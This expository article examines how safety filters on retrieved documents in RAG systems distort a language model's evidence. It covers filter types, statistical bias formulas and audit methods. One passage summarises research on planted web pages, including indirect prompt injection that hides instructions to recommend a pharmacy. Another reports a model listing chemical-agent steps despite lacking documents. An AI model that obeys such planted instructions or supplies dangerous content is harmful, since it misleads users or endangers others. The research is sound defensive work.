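# How Safety Filtering of Retrieved Documents Affects a Language Model's Answers

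## How safety filters act on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model to use in answering a question. Assistants that search the web and company tools that answer from internal files both work this way. Many such systems place a safety filter between the search and the model. The filter removes, masks or demotes retrieved documents that it classifies as harmful, manipulated or unreliable.

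The filter protects users from bad documents, but it also changes the evidence behind an answer. If a search finds nine documents and the filter removes five, the model answers from the remaining four. Even if all four are accurate, the answer can be wrong or one-sided if the other five supported a different conclusion. How much this matters depends on which documents the filter removes, whether the model or anyone else can tell that some are missing, and how the model handles the gap.

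### From question to answer

OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* contains a sample request about how doctors use semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic, to treat diabetes. This is a good question to trace through a system because the open web has trial reports and regulators' pages on the drug, as well as sellers of counterfeits and many personal anecdotes.

The system begins by turning the question into search queries. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI search engines split a complex question into several sub-queries, so this one might become separate searches for dosing, trial results and side effects. Sometimes the system doesn't search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, Claude answers directly when a request draws on established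 facts. It then relies on parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and can state without a document. A model still has that knowledge when it receives documents, and can fall back on it when a filter has removed some of them.

The search returns the candidate pool, which is all the documents found for the question before any filter acts. In a company's own system, these come from a collection that staff can inspect in advance, while documents from the open web can come from anywhere, in an order the developer does not control. A ranking step sorts the pool by expected usefulness and usually keeps only the top few. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system built to study unreliable search results. By default, the system passes five pages to the model and cuts each one off at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

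Then the filter acts. In the common design it gives each document a score, say the estimated probability that the document is harmful, and removes those that reach a threshold. Write $C$ for the candidate pool, $s(d)$ for the score of document $d$ and $t$ for the threshold. The surviving set, the documents that reach the model, is

$$S = \{d \in C : s(d) < t\}.$$

Suppose a rogue pharmacy's page scores 0.9, a forum thread recommending reckless doses 0.7, a medical journal's report on an accidental overdose 0.6 and the official drug label 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removes the first three. The journal report is a false positive: a legitimate document that the filter removes. Raising the threshold to 0.65 saves it. Raising it to 0.8 lets the forum thread through as well, which is a miss. The threshold at which an operator actually runs the filter is its operating point, and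 it fixes both kinds of error together. (How often real filters remove legitimate documents is a matter for measurement, and the rates vary a lot.)

The order of ranking and filtering also affects how many pages the model gets. If the filter acts before the cut to five pages, the sixth-ranked page replaces a removed one, but if it acts afterwards, the model gets fewer pages.

The system then adds the documents that pass the filter to the model's context, the text the model works from, together with the question. The model writes an answer, usually with citations, but these show only part of what happened in the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries and found that AI search engines cited 4.3 web addresses per response on average, against 10.3 on the first results page of Google or Bing. They note that an engine may process more pages than it cites. OpenAI gives developers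 a "sources" field that lists every address the model consulted, but this list leaves out any documents that were filtered out beforehand.

### What filters look for

Content classifiers estimate whether a text is harmful or toxic, for example because it gives instructions for violence, contains hate speech or encourages self-harm. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, and they can disagree widely. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran all three on the same 6,920 model answers to dangerous questions. They counted an answer as unsafe for ShieldGemma if its probability exceeded 0.5 under any of four policies. On fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0%, WildGuard 19.0% and Llama Guard 15.8%. Rates for retrieved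 documents may differ, but two operators who filter harmful content with different classifiers will probably lose documents on different subjects.

Other filters look for planted false documents. An attacker writes a page, or slips a file into a company's collection, so that the search will find it and the model will repeat its claim. Such a text need not be offensive, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to catch it. Dong and colleagues asked an ordinary language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick unreliable pages out of the search results, and it caught 44.2% of the pages they had planted. Most of the pages it caught had been written with little effort to make them look genuine, and Dong and colleagues had not tried to make the planted pages stealthy, so a careful forger would probably evade the detector more often.

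A planted page can also contain hidden instructions written for the model rather than the human reader, such as an order to recommend a certain pharmacy. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Models have become better at ignoring such instructions. In the same tests, GPT-5 followed none of the planted instructions when it ran its own searches, but it was still vulnerable to other kinds of bad page. Misinformation was the most damaging kind on average.

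Source filters screen documents by publisher. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for queries resembling those of real users and traced 380 of them, or 4.3%, to content farms and similar sites with shallow text, heavy advertising or no verifiable sources. In a report under the European Union's code on disinformation, Microsoft describes using "defensive search" for Bing and its generative features. It says this approach uses trustworthiness indicators and early warnings from outside fact-checkers, news publishers and research organisations.

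The domain list is the crudest method and the one that providers document best. It either blocks named sites or allows only named sites. OpenAI's semaglutide sample allows five domains, including PubMed and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Because a domain list ignores what each page contains, blocking Wikipedia removes its article on semaglutide along with any bad articles, and allowing Wikipedia admits every article. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found the answers to all their dangerous questions in Wikipedia, so a list that allows the site would not have stopped them.

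A relevance filter can look very much like any of these from outside, but it has a different job: it drops documents for being off topic. Claude's web search has one, under the name "dynamic filtering". The model writes and runs a short program that discards irrelevant results before they reach its context, which also saves tokens. There is a good reason to want this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five models 1,000 harmless questions and measured accuracy of 82% to 92% when the documents held the answer, but 20% to 33% when they mixed distracting documents with a capped amount of the needed evidence. (The cap accounts for some of that fall, so distraction is not the whole story.)

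Unlike a properly working relevance filter, a safety filter often removes documents that would have helped the model answer. The overdose report in the semaglutide example is on topic, and the answer to a question about maximum doses may depend on it. An operator who logs safety and relevance removals under one heading cannot tell whether the filters removed useful documents.

### What happens to a flagged document

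The simplest thing a filter can do is delete retrieved text. *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to language models, calls a check on this text a "retrieval rail". According to its documentation, the rail can reject a chunk, which keeps it out of the prompt. Unless the developer adds a notice, the prompt then looks the same as it would if the search had never found that chunk.

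Two of Anthropic's tools differ in whether Claude can tell that a rule blocked content. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide to the tool Claude uses to open a particular page, lists an error code, "url_not_allowed", for an address that domain rules block, so Claude can tell that the page was off limits. Claude's web search has six error codes for problems such as rate limits, invalid queries and outages, but none for results that a rule removed. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list. If every good result for a question were on blocked domains, Claude would presumably get the same empty list as for a question nobody has written about.

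When a filter deletes sound pages but misses an unreliable one, less remains to contradict the unreliable page, which may then have more influence on the answer. Dong and colleagues found that an unreliable page swayed answers more often when the model received fewer results beside it. They changed the number of results directly rather than with a filter, so applying their finding to filters is an inference, though a natural one.

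Redaction masks part of a document and leaves the rest in place. A retrieval rail can do this to hide sensitive data, and AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications using Amazon Bedrock* describes software that detects and masks sensitive entities in documents. The model can infer that text is missing if redaction leaves a visible placeholder, but not if it deletes a sentence without marking the gap. If the deleted sentence qualified a claim, the claim appears without its caveat but is still attributed to the original source.

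Demotion moves a document down the ranking. Its effect depends on how many documents the system passes to the model. If the system passes only the top five, demoting a page from third place to ninth removes it from the model's input.

A filter can also keep the document and attach a label. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* describes warnings and public service announcements that Bing may show where results could be harmful or misleading. These notices are meant for people, so a developer who wants a model to take them into account has to add them to its context. Labelling is the only one of the four actions that gives the model both the full text and a warning about it.

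### Why operators filter

The case for filtering is fairly strong. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who exposed a private key and lost about $2,500 by using code from ChatGPT. The code came from an unreliable page that the search had returned. They also tested the effect of search more systematically by asking a small model 1,000 health questions with and without it. Search reversed the model's yes-or-no position 46 times, often towards accepting risky or unverified treatments.

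The main experiment tested 17 models on 300 harmless queries, adding one planted page to the genuine search results. The worst configuration, GPT-4.1-mini with a fixed search step, produced the unsafe outcome in 90.5% of trials. The safest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calling the search tool itself, did so in 4.6%. These rates are for 2025 models and measure susceptibility when a bad page is present, not how often users encounter one. Adding a general warning about unreliable websites to the prompt did little, but filtering the results with the GPT-4.1-mini detector roughly halved the unsafe outcomes. The same model could often identify a bad page when asked to look for one but relied on such pages when answering, which is a decent reason to make the check a separate component.

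*RAG-Safety-Bench* looks at a different danger, in which the user asks for something harmful and the documents supply it. Earlier work by Bang An, Shiyue Zhang and Mark Dredze, *RAG LLMs are not safer* (2025), had found that retrieval made models less safe even though 94.7% of the retrieved documents were themselves safe. If that were the whole story, a document filter would be aimed at the wrong target. Indira Saravanan and Fraser set out to separate the possible causes by fixing the documents in advance, with no live search. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions:

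- no documents, with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge;
- an "oracle" document that contained the answer, in full or in part;
- on-topic documents, usually three, that did not contain it;
- random harmless documents on subjects such as birds and gardens.

A separate model judged whether each response conveyed the specific dangerous content. The table gives the percentage that did.

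| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These figures measure accuracy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser scored harmfulness separately, by majority vote of the three classifiers. Those rates were lower, partly because the classifiers missed some responses that probably should have been flagged. But the broad pattern was the same, with every model giving the most harmful responses when a document contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. This is evidence against the idea that a long context alone weakens a model's safety training.

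The difference between the oracle and on-topic columns shows roughly what a perfect filter would achieve by removing the document with the dangerous answer and leaving the harmless documents on the same topic. Accuracy on the harmful questions falls by between 28 and 72 percentage points, which is a large benefit. The first column is a less clean comparison because, in the three conditions with documents, the models were told to answer only from what they received.

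With on-topic documents, Qwen's responses stayed clearly more harmful than they were with no documents, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell back to about their own no-document levels or lower and Phi ended slightly above its own. On one question about a chemical agent, Qwen refused to answer when it had no documents. Given on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the information but still listed steps, evidently from parametric knowledge, which no document filter could have removed.

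As the documents became less relevant, more refusals cited missing information. When asked about a violent method in a particular text, Phi with no documents declined because the subject was harmful. With random documents, it replied that they were about gardening and did not mention the text. The second response is an abstention, which means the model declined because it lacked evidence, not because the request was dangerous. Harmful answers can therefore become less common after an operator installs a filter simply because material is missing. The missing material can also prevent the model from answering a patient's ordinary question about doses.

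All five models are small by the standards of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

### What search providers disclose

The large providers document the controls they give developers much more fully than any filtering they do themselves. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. Its guide describes no safety filter on search results, and it offers a list of consulted pages but not of removed ones. Anthropic accepts an allowlist or a blocklist in a request, and lets an organisation's administrator restrict domains for everyone. Its guide doesn't describe a safety filter on results either. Both providers may still run one, but a developer cannot find out from the guides whether they do or where the threshold is set.

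Google comes closest to publishing an operating point. Google Cloud lets developers exclude up to 2,000 domains by default and also set a "blocking confidence", at or above which the service blocks a site from the results. This second setting applies to phishing sites, which impersonate others to steal information. Deno's *GoogleCloudAiplatformV1ToolGoogleSearch*, a public rendering of the interface's definition, lists six levels, from "low and above" to "only extremely high". Developers can therefore choose how strict to be, but the level names don't indicate how many legitimate sites each level blocks. Google notes in its programming library reference that neither setting works in the Gemini API.

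Microsoft publishes more about the purposes of filtering and the steps before and after retrieval. *Use public websites to improve generative answers*, which covers its Copilot Studio product, describes how the service moderates and rewrites the query, searches only the domains the customer has configured, and then runs grounding and provenance checks on the results. Microsoft's transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot defines classifiers broadly, as machine learning models that sort data into labelled classes. One use it gives is detecting potentially harmful content that users submit or the system generates. That example does not mention retrieved pages, though it does not rule out other uses. Similarly, the reference design in AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* checks the incoming question before retrieval and the finished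 answer after it.

Outsiders can test some of this filtering. A developer using OpenAI's search compared the returned source lists with a blocklist and reported, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked sites sometimes still appeared. This is a single forum post and may describe a bug that has since been fixed. Outsiders can use a list of consulted pages to find sites that should have been removed, but not to find sound pages that the provider removed before compiling the list.

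## Predicting when removal will bias the conclusion

The effect of filtering on the conclusion depends much more on whether the removed documents lean the same way as those that remain than on how many are removed. A filter can delete most of the search results without changing the conclusion, or delete a few pages and reverse it.

A stance score measures how far a document opposes or supports a claim, from -1 to +1. Selective-evidence bias is the error that arises when the documents left after filtering lean in a different direction from the full retrieved set. An operator can often predict this bias from a few quantities before running any model.

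### Why losing documents is not in itself bias

Suppose a search finds ten documents about a claim, six in favour and four against, and a filter deletes seven of them at random. On average, the remaining three will split 60 to 40, like the original ten, but any particular three can lean the other way. In 40 of the 120 ways to pick three documents from ten, the opposing documents outnumber the supporting ones. So one time in three, the model receives mostly opposing documents about a claim that most of the original ten favour.

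This is a real problem, but it is noise rather than bias. It shrinks as more documents survive (with seven survivors out of ten, the chance of a false majority falls to one in six), and over many questions the share of supporting documents among the survivors is too high about as often as it is too low. But if a filter removes opposing documents at a higher rate than supporting ones, it skews the evidence in the same direction across questions. Searching for more documents doesn't correct this, because the same filter skews those too.

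### Three ways for documents to go missing

Statisticians face this problem when survey questions go unanswered or patients drop out of trials. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps, and textbooks now sort missing data into three cases based on those conditions. Here, $y$ is a document's stance and $x$ is the information still on record after the document is removed, such as its domain and date.

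Documents are missing completely at random if the chance of removal depends on neither $x$ nor $y$. Imagine a filter that sends each document to an outside classifier. The classifier times out on one document in ten, whatever the document contains, and the system drops anything it could not check. The model gets less evidence, but the evidence has no tilt. (If long documents time out more often, and long documents tend to be trial reports, this case no longer applies.)

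Documents are missing at random if the chance of removal depends on $x$ but, among documents with the same $x$, not on $y$. Despite the name, such removal can be systematic. For example, suppose a pool of 100 pages on whether a drug's side effects are severe has 50 journal pages, of which 40% support the claim, and 50 forum pages, of which 80% do. Overall, 60% of the pages support it. A source filter then removes 10% of the journal pages and 60% of the forum pages, regardless of what they claim. Of the 65 pages left, 18 of the 45 journal pages and 16 of the 20 forum pages support the claim, so overall support falls to 52%. An operator who logged the source types can recover the 60% figure by giving each type its original weight. This works only if some pages of each type survive, so it fails if a domain list blocks the whole forum.

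Documents are missing not at random if the chance of removal depends on $y$ even among documents with the same $x$. A toxicity classifier can cause this without anyone intending it. If it reacts to descriptions of injury, and journal articles that report harm contain more of them, it will remove those articles more often than other journal articles. The log will show that some journal articles were removed, but not whether they reported harm.

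A simulation in an online textbook, *Missing data mechanism*, compares estimates under three kinds of missing data. Estimates from the complete records alone were close to the truth when data were missing completely at random, but biased when data were missing at random or missing not at random. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, corrected the bias when data were missing at random but only reduced it when data were missing not at random.

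The case can differ between the operator and the model. An operator who keeps the removed documents can read them, so they are not missing for the operator. The model usually has only the remaining documents and no count of those removed. The operator could therefore quickly correct for a removal pattern that the model may be unable to correct for.

Predicting whether removal will bias one answer is also different from predicting whether the filter will bias answers in general. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows that statisticians have used the term both for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred and for every pattern that could have occurred. It describes a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a dataset with nothing missing. Heitjan held that the dataset met the condition, while Diggle held that it did not,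 because the chance of observing a value depended on the value. Both were right under their own definitions. By analogy, a filter that tends to remove critical pages may happen to remove none for a given question. Removal then doesn't bias that answer, but this is no evidence that the filter will leave other answers unbiased.

A more detailed log does not guarantee that documents are missing at random. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) report that machine-learning research mostly makes this assumption by default, and they object to it. They see no general reason why recording more variables should make the assumption truer, and they quote Roderick Little, a frequent collaborator of Rubin, conceding that the observed data usually cannot settle whether it holds. A filter's operator can test the assumption by reading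 some of the removed documents, whereas most survey researchers cannot examine their missing data.

### How far the balance shifts

Suppose the pool holds $N$ documents that take a side, and a share $p$ of them support the claim. The filter removes a fraction $a$ of the supporting documents and a fraction $b$ of the opposing ones. Then $Np(1-a)$ supporting documents survive and $N(1-p)(1-b)$ opposing ones do. Dividing the supporting survivors by all survivors cancels $N$ and gives the surviving share of support:

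$$p_S = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a pool is evenly split, so $p = 0.5$, and a filter removes 10% of the supporting documents and 40% of the opposing ones. Supporting documents then make up $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6$ of those that remain, which turns the even split into a 60 to 40 majority.

The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{p_S}{1-p_S} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

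The filter multiplies the odds of support by the ratio of the two survival rates, here $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. The total number of removals has no separate effect. The table applies the formula to several pools and filters.

| Support in pool | Supporting documents removed | Opposing documents removed | All documents removed | Support among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% | 60% |
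| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 52% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 94% | 83% |
| 45% | 10% | 40% | 26.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% | 93% |

A filter can remove 80% of the documents on each side without changing the balance, but removing only a quarter of all documents can shift it considerably if the removals are uneven. The third and fourth rows have the same eight-point gap between removal rates, but the gap shifts the balance far more under the strict filter because so few documents survive on either side. Tightening a threshold can therefore worsen the balance even if the gap stays the same size.

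Removal is most likely to flip the majority in a pool near an even split, and it barely changes the balance of a lopsided one. With a ratio of 1.5, any pool with between 40% and 50% support ends up with a majority in favour, as in the fifth row. This is one reason to expect biased conclusions on contested questions in particular.

Replacing the removed pages with lower-ranked ones does not restore the balance, because the replacements have passed the same filter. If lower-ranked pages have the same split as the rest of the pool, the expected share is still 60%.

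Counting documents treats a large trial and a blog post as equals, so the formula is only a first estimate. Stance scores allow for degrees of support. Let $R$ be 1 if a document survives and 0 if it does not, $m_C$ the mean stance of the pool and $m_S$ the mean stance of the surviving set. Then

$$m_S - m_C = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, y)}{\Pr(R = 1)},$$

where the covariance measures how strongly survival and stance go together. In the example, with scores of +1 and -1, the covariance is 0.15 and the survival rate 0.75, so the mean moves from 0 to +0.2. If survival and stance are uncorrelated in the pool, the shift is zero.

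A rule that ignores stance can still produce a strong correlation. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) models people who judge between two theories and ignore weak evidence to save effort. This usually helps, because weak evidence mostly adds noise. It misleads them when the evidence for one theory is strong but rare and the evidence against it is weak but common. One example is the belief, not uncommon among maternity nurses, that a full moon brings more births. A busy night under a full moon is memorable, while each ordinary night is only weak evidence against the belief.

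The same thing could happen with documents. Suppose a drug does not cause liver failure, but two of the 1,000 pages about it describe a patient who took it and then fell ill by coincidence. If the drug did cause liver failure, there might be six such pages. A quality filter that drops pages with little evidential weight would leave only the alarming pages in either case, even though its designer never considered stance. In the formula, $a$ would be near 0 and $b$ near 1.

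### When nobody reads the removed documents

The formula needs $a$ and $b$, and an operator who has never examined the removed documents knows neither. But the operator usually knows how many there were, and this is enough to put limits on the pool's mean. If a fraction $r$ of the pool is gone and the removed documents have mean stance $m_R$, then

$$m_C = (1-r)\,m_S + r\,m_R.$$

Only $m_R$ is unknown, and it cannot lie outside the range from -1 to +1. So

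$$(1-r)\,m_S - r \;\le\; m_C \;\le\; (1-r)\,m_S + r.$$

Suppose the filter removed 30% of the documents and the remaining ones average +0.4, which looks like fairly clear support. The remaining documents contribute $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ to the mean of the full pool, and the removed ones can add or subtract up to 0.3, so the full mean lies between -0.02 and 0.58. Without further information, the operator cannot tell whether the pool as a whole supports or opposes the claim.

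Dominitz and Manski give the same derivation for outcomes between 0 and 1, where the width of the interval equals the missing share. Their example is an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those who did favoured Donald Trump. With no assumption about the rest, Trump's support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski stress that a bigger poll with the same response rate would have the same problem. Likewise, retrieving 300 documents instead of 30 leaves the interval just as wide if the filter still removes 30%.

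These limits are deliberately pessimistic. In the stance example, the pool's mean falls below zero only if the removed documents average below about -0.93, so nearly all of them would have to strongly oppose the claim. That is very unlikely for a spam filter, but it is roughly what we should expect from a filter designed to remove pages that contradict an official position.

Dominitz and Manski use the term "bounded-variation assumption" for a middle option between assuming nothing and assuming that documents are missing at random. The analyst limits how far the missing cases can differ from the observed ones. If the removed documents' mean is within 0.5 of the survivors' mean of +0.4, the pool's mean is within $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ of +0.4, or between 0.25 and 0.55, so it is positive. The weak point is the 0.5 limit, which needs evidence to support it. Pollsters would have to follow up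 with people who refused to answer to get that evidence, whereas a filter's operator can score a random sample of removed documents.

A model behind a filter that deletes silently cannot do even the first calculation, because it doesn't know $r$.

### Readers who know the rule and readers who do not

A reader who knows the filter's removal rates can calculate how the original pool was split. If the surviving documents split 60 to 40, and the filter removed 10% of the first side and 40% of the second, multiplying the surviving odds of 1.5 by $0.6/0.9$ gives 1, which means the pool was even. A reader who does not know the rates would assume that 60% of the pool was on the first side. The correction cannot recover the dose or the caveat that a missing page contained. It also fails if the filter removed every opposing document, because the survivors would all be on one side however many opposing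 documents the pool had held.

Yudkowsky (2007) gives a purer example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A coin is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Calculating the probability under three possible rules confirms this.

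| Speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose three flips in advance and report them | 0.89 |
| Report three of the heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 0.59 |
| Report every head and no tails | 0.06 |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker chose in advance which flips to report, three heads give odds of 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head, the seven unmentioned flips were tails, and the odds drop to 1 to 16. Under the middle rule, the listener learns only that at least three of the ten flips were heads. That happens 99.7% of the time with the coin that favours heads and 70.1% of the time with the one that favours tails, so the report is only weak evidence that the coin favours heads. The same true sentence can therefore be good evidence for or against a conclusion, depending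 on how the speaker chose what to report.

The absence of further evidence can also be informative. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky argues that someone listening to a one-sided case should become more confident in its conclusion with each point, then much less confident when the speaker stops, because the speaker evidently has no more points. A model could draw a similar inference from a short list of search results, but only if it knows how long the list normally is. The essay also warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting unwelcome evidence on the grounds that someone filtered it.

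In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated surveys of coronavirus antibodies. The simulation included the process that kept people or test results out of the data. On 1,000 simulated datasets, the network estimated the share of people infected more accurately than raw counts or the usual reweighting did. Reweighting did equally well when no test results were missing, so the network's advantage came from allowing for the missing results. That advantage depends on simulating the right selection process.

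A reader who doesn't know the exact rule may still know the motive behind it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. A buyer who can detect concealment assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Withholding facts therefore loses him sales, and in equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour) he discloses everything relevant. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

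Both results depend on the buyer knowing that something is missing. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman holds, but does not explore it. A model behind a silent filter is usually in that position. The comparison is also limited because a salesman hides bad news on purpose, while a filter may have removed only spam, so a model that treated every removal as suppressed counter-evidence would overcorrect.

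Knowing the selection rule may not be enough, at least for people. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran an experiment at the University of Bonn with participants who knew exactly how the selection worked. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the side of the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer control questions about this rule before they could start.

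In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so 70 was a fair estimate for each, and the right answer was 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and gave an average answer of 109.8. Participants who had to infer the hidden numbers gave an average answer of 119.4.

Across all eight rounds, the typical answer fell roughly halfway between the correct one and the plain average of the visible numbers. However, among participants who followed a stable strategy, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. Telling participants the right answer after each round did not help, but an on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers never came to mind. A language model may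 do better or worse than these participants, but the results show that a reader who is told the filter's rule won't necessarily apply it.

### The candidate pool or the truth

Everything so far has measured the surviving set against the candidate pool. Most users care about the truth, and the two standards can conflict.

Consider the false claim that a herbal supplement cures type 1 diabetes. Suppose a search returns six sellers' pages that support it, each scoring +1, and four medical pages that reject it, each scoring -1. The pool's mean is +0.2. A filter removes five of the sellers' pages, and the mean of the survivors is -0.6. Judged against the pool, this is a severe distortion that reverses the sign. Judged against the truth, which would score -1, it is a large improvement. Writing $T$ for the score of the true answer,

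$$m_S - T = (m_S - m_C) + (m_C - T).$$

The first term on the right is the shift the filter causes, here -0.8. The second is the error already in the pool, here +1.2. They partly cancel, leaving an error of 0.4. A filter reduces the error when its shift offsets some of the pool's error without overshooting, and increases it when the two have the same sign.

The pool has errors because it is a selection. Search engines rank pages, sellers and forgers add their own, and publication bias keeps some findings from being published. Even a perfect match with the pool therefore doesn't prove accuracy. Dominitz and Manski describe a similar distinction in research on treatments, between internal validity (the finding holds for the group studied) and external validity (it carries over to the group that matters). They criticise researchers who settle for the first because it is easier to establish.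 The same criticism applies to an operator who reports only how closely the remaining documents match the pool.

An operator who wants to remove false documents needs a way to identify them. If the filter removes documents that disagree with current guidance, it moves answers towards the truth where the guidance is right, but where the guidance is wrong, it moves them away from the truth and also removes the documents that could have revealed the mistake.

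Testing a filter on questions with known answers can show whether its removals depend on a document's accuracy or its stance. Suppose half the documents in a pool support a claim and half oppose it, and a filter removes 50% of false documents and 10% of true ones. If the claim is true, the opposing documents are the false ones, so the supporting share of the remaining documents rises to 64%. If the claim is false, that share falls to 36%. A filter that always removes 10% of supporting documents and 40% of opposing ones raises the share to 60% whether or not the claim is true. The two filters would look almost equally good on a test set of only true claims, so the set needs both true and false claims, and they should resemble the questions users ask.

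When nobody yet knows the answer to a question, the operator cannot compute the distance to the truth. The only standard available is then the pool of retrieved documents, which the operator can correct for defects unrelated to stance, such as duplicate pages and proven forgeries.

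## Measuring which legitimate documents the filter removes

To predict how a filter will shift the balance of evidence, an operator needs to know how often it removes legitimate documents from each side. The operator can't get this from the filter's own scores, so someone has to read samples of both the removed and the passed documents and judge where the filter was wrong.

### Sampling and labelling

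The audit needs a log of every document in the candidate pool, including the question, the full text, the filter's score, the threshold and the outcome. If the system logs only the documents that pass, nobody can check the removals later. The search service may drop pages from blocked domains before the operator receives anything, so the operator can run each question with and without the blocklist and compare the results. Outsiders once measured overblocking by Google's SafeSearch in much the same way. For redacted documents, the audit should check the masked passage. A demoted document counts as removed if it falls below the ranking cutoff.

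Filters usually remove only a small share of documents, so a simple random sample contains few removed ones. Suppose a filter handles 20,000 documents in a week and removes 1,000. A random sample of 600 would include only about 30 removed documents. The operator can instead sample 200 removed documents and 400 passed ones, which takes the same reading time but gives much more information about the removals. The operator then scales each group's results up to the group's full size.

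Readers should see the removed and kept documents mixed together, without the filter's verdicts, because a reader who knows that the filter rejected a page will probably look harder for something wrong with it.

They also need to define "legitimate" before they start. One workable definition is any document that does not break the filter's written rule, whatever it concludes. Under a rule against encouraging dangerous drug use, the filter in the semaglutide example correctly removed the forum thread but should have kept the journal's overdose report. Some documents will be hard to classify, so readers need an "unsure" option. The operator can then calculate the error rates twice, counting the unsure documents first as legitimate and then as rule-breaking. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the rule probably needs rewriting.

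Readers should also record each document's relevance and stance, because error rates have to be calculated separately for each side. A language model can do much of this labelling if people check its ratings. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used a GPT-4 model to rate web pages for relevance and stance on five-point scales. Two people then rated 300 of the pages without seeing the model's ratings. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance between human and model. Between the two people it was 0.77 and 0.83, so the model agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. Their stance scale ran from discouraging a harmful act to enabling it, so an operator who audits medical claims would need a different scale and would have to check the model's ratings again. Using the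 filter's own model to label the documents is unwise, because it may repeat its mistakes.

### Calculating the error rates

Suppose the readers find that 120 of the 200 removed documents were legitimate, and that 8 of the 400 passed documents were bad. Scaling up gives these estimates for the week:

| | Removed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 600 | 18,620 | 19,220 |
| Bad | 400 | 380 | 780 |
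| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that the filter removes:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{600}{600 + 18{,}620} \approx 3.1\%.$$

The miss rate is the share of bad documents that it lets through:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{380}{380 + 400} \approx 49\%.$$

A third figure, the share of removals that were mistakes, is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. People often confuse this with the false-positive rate. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its filter wrongly removes only 3% of legitimate documents, even though most of the documents it removes are legitimate. This happens because bad documents are rare, making up 3.9% of the pool in the example, close to the 4.3% that Dong and colleagues found in ordinary search results.

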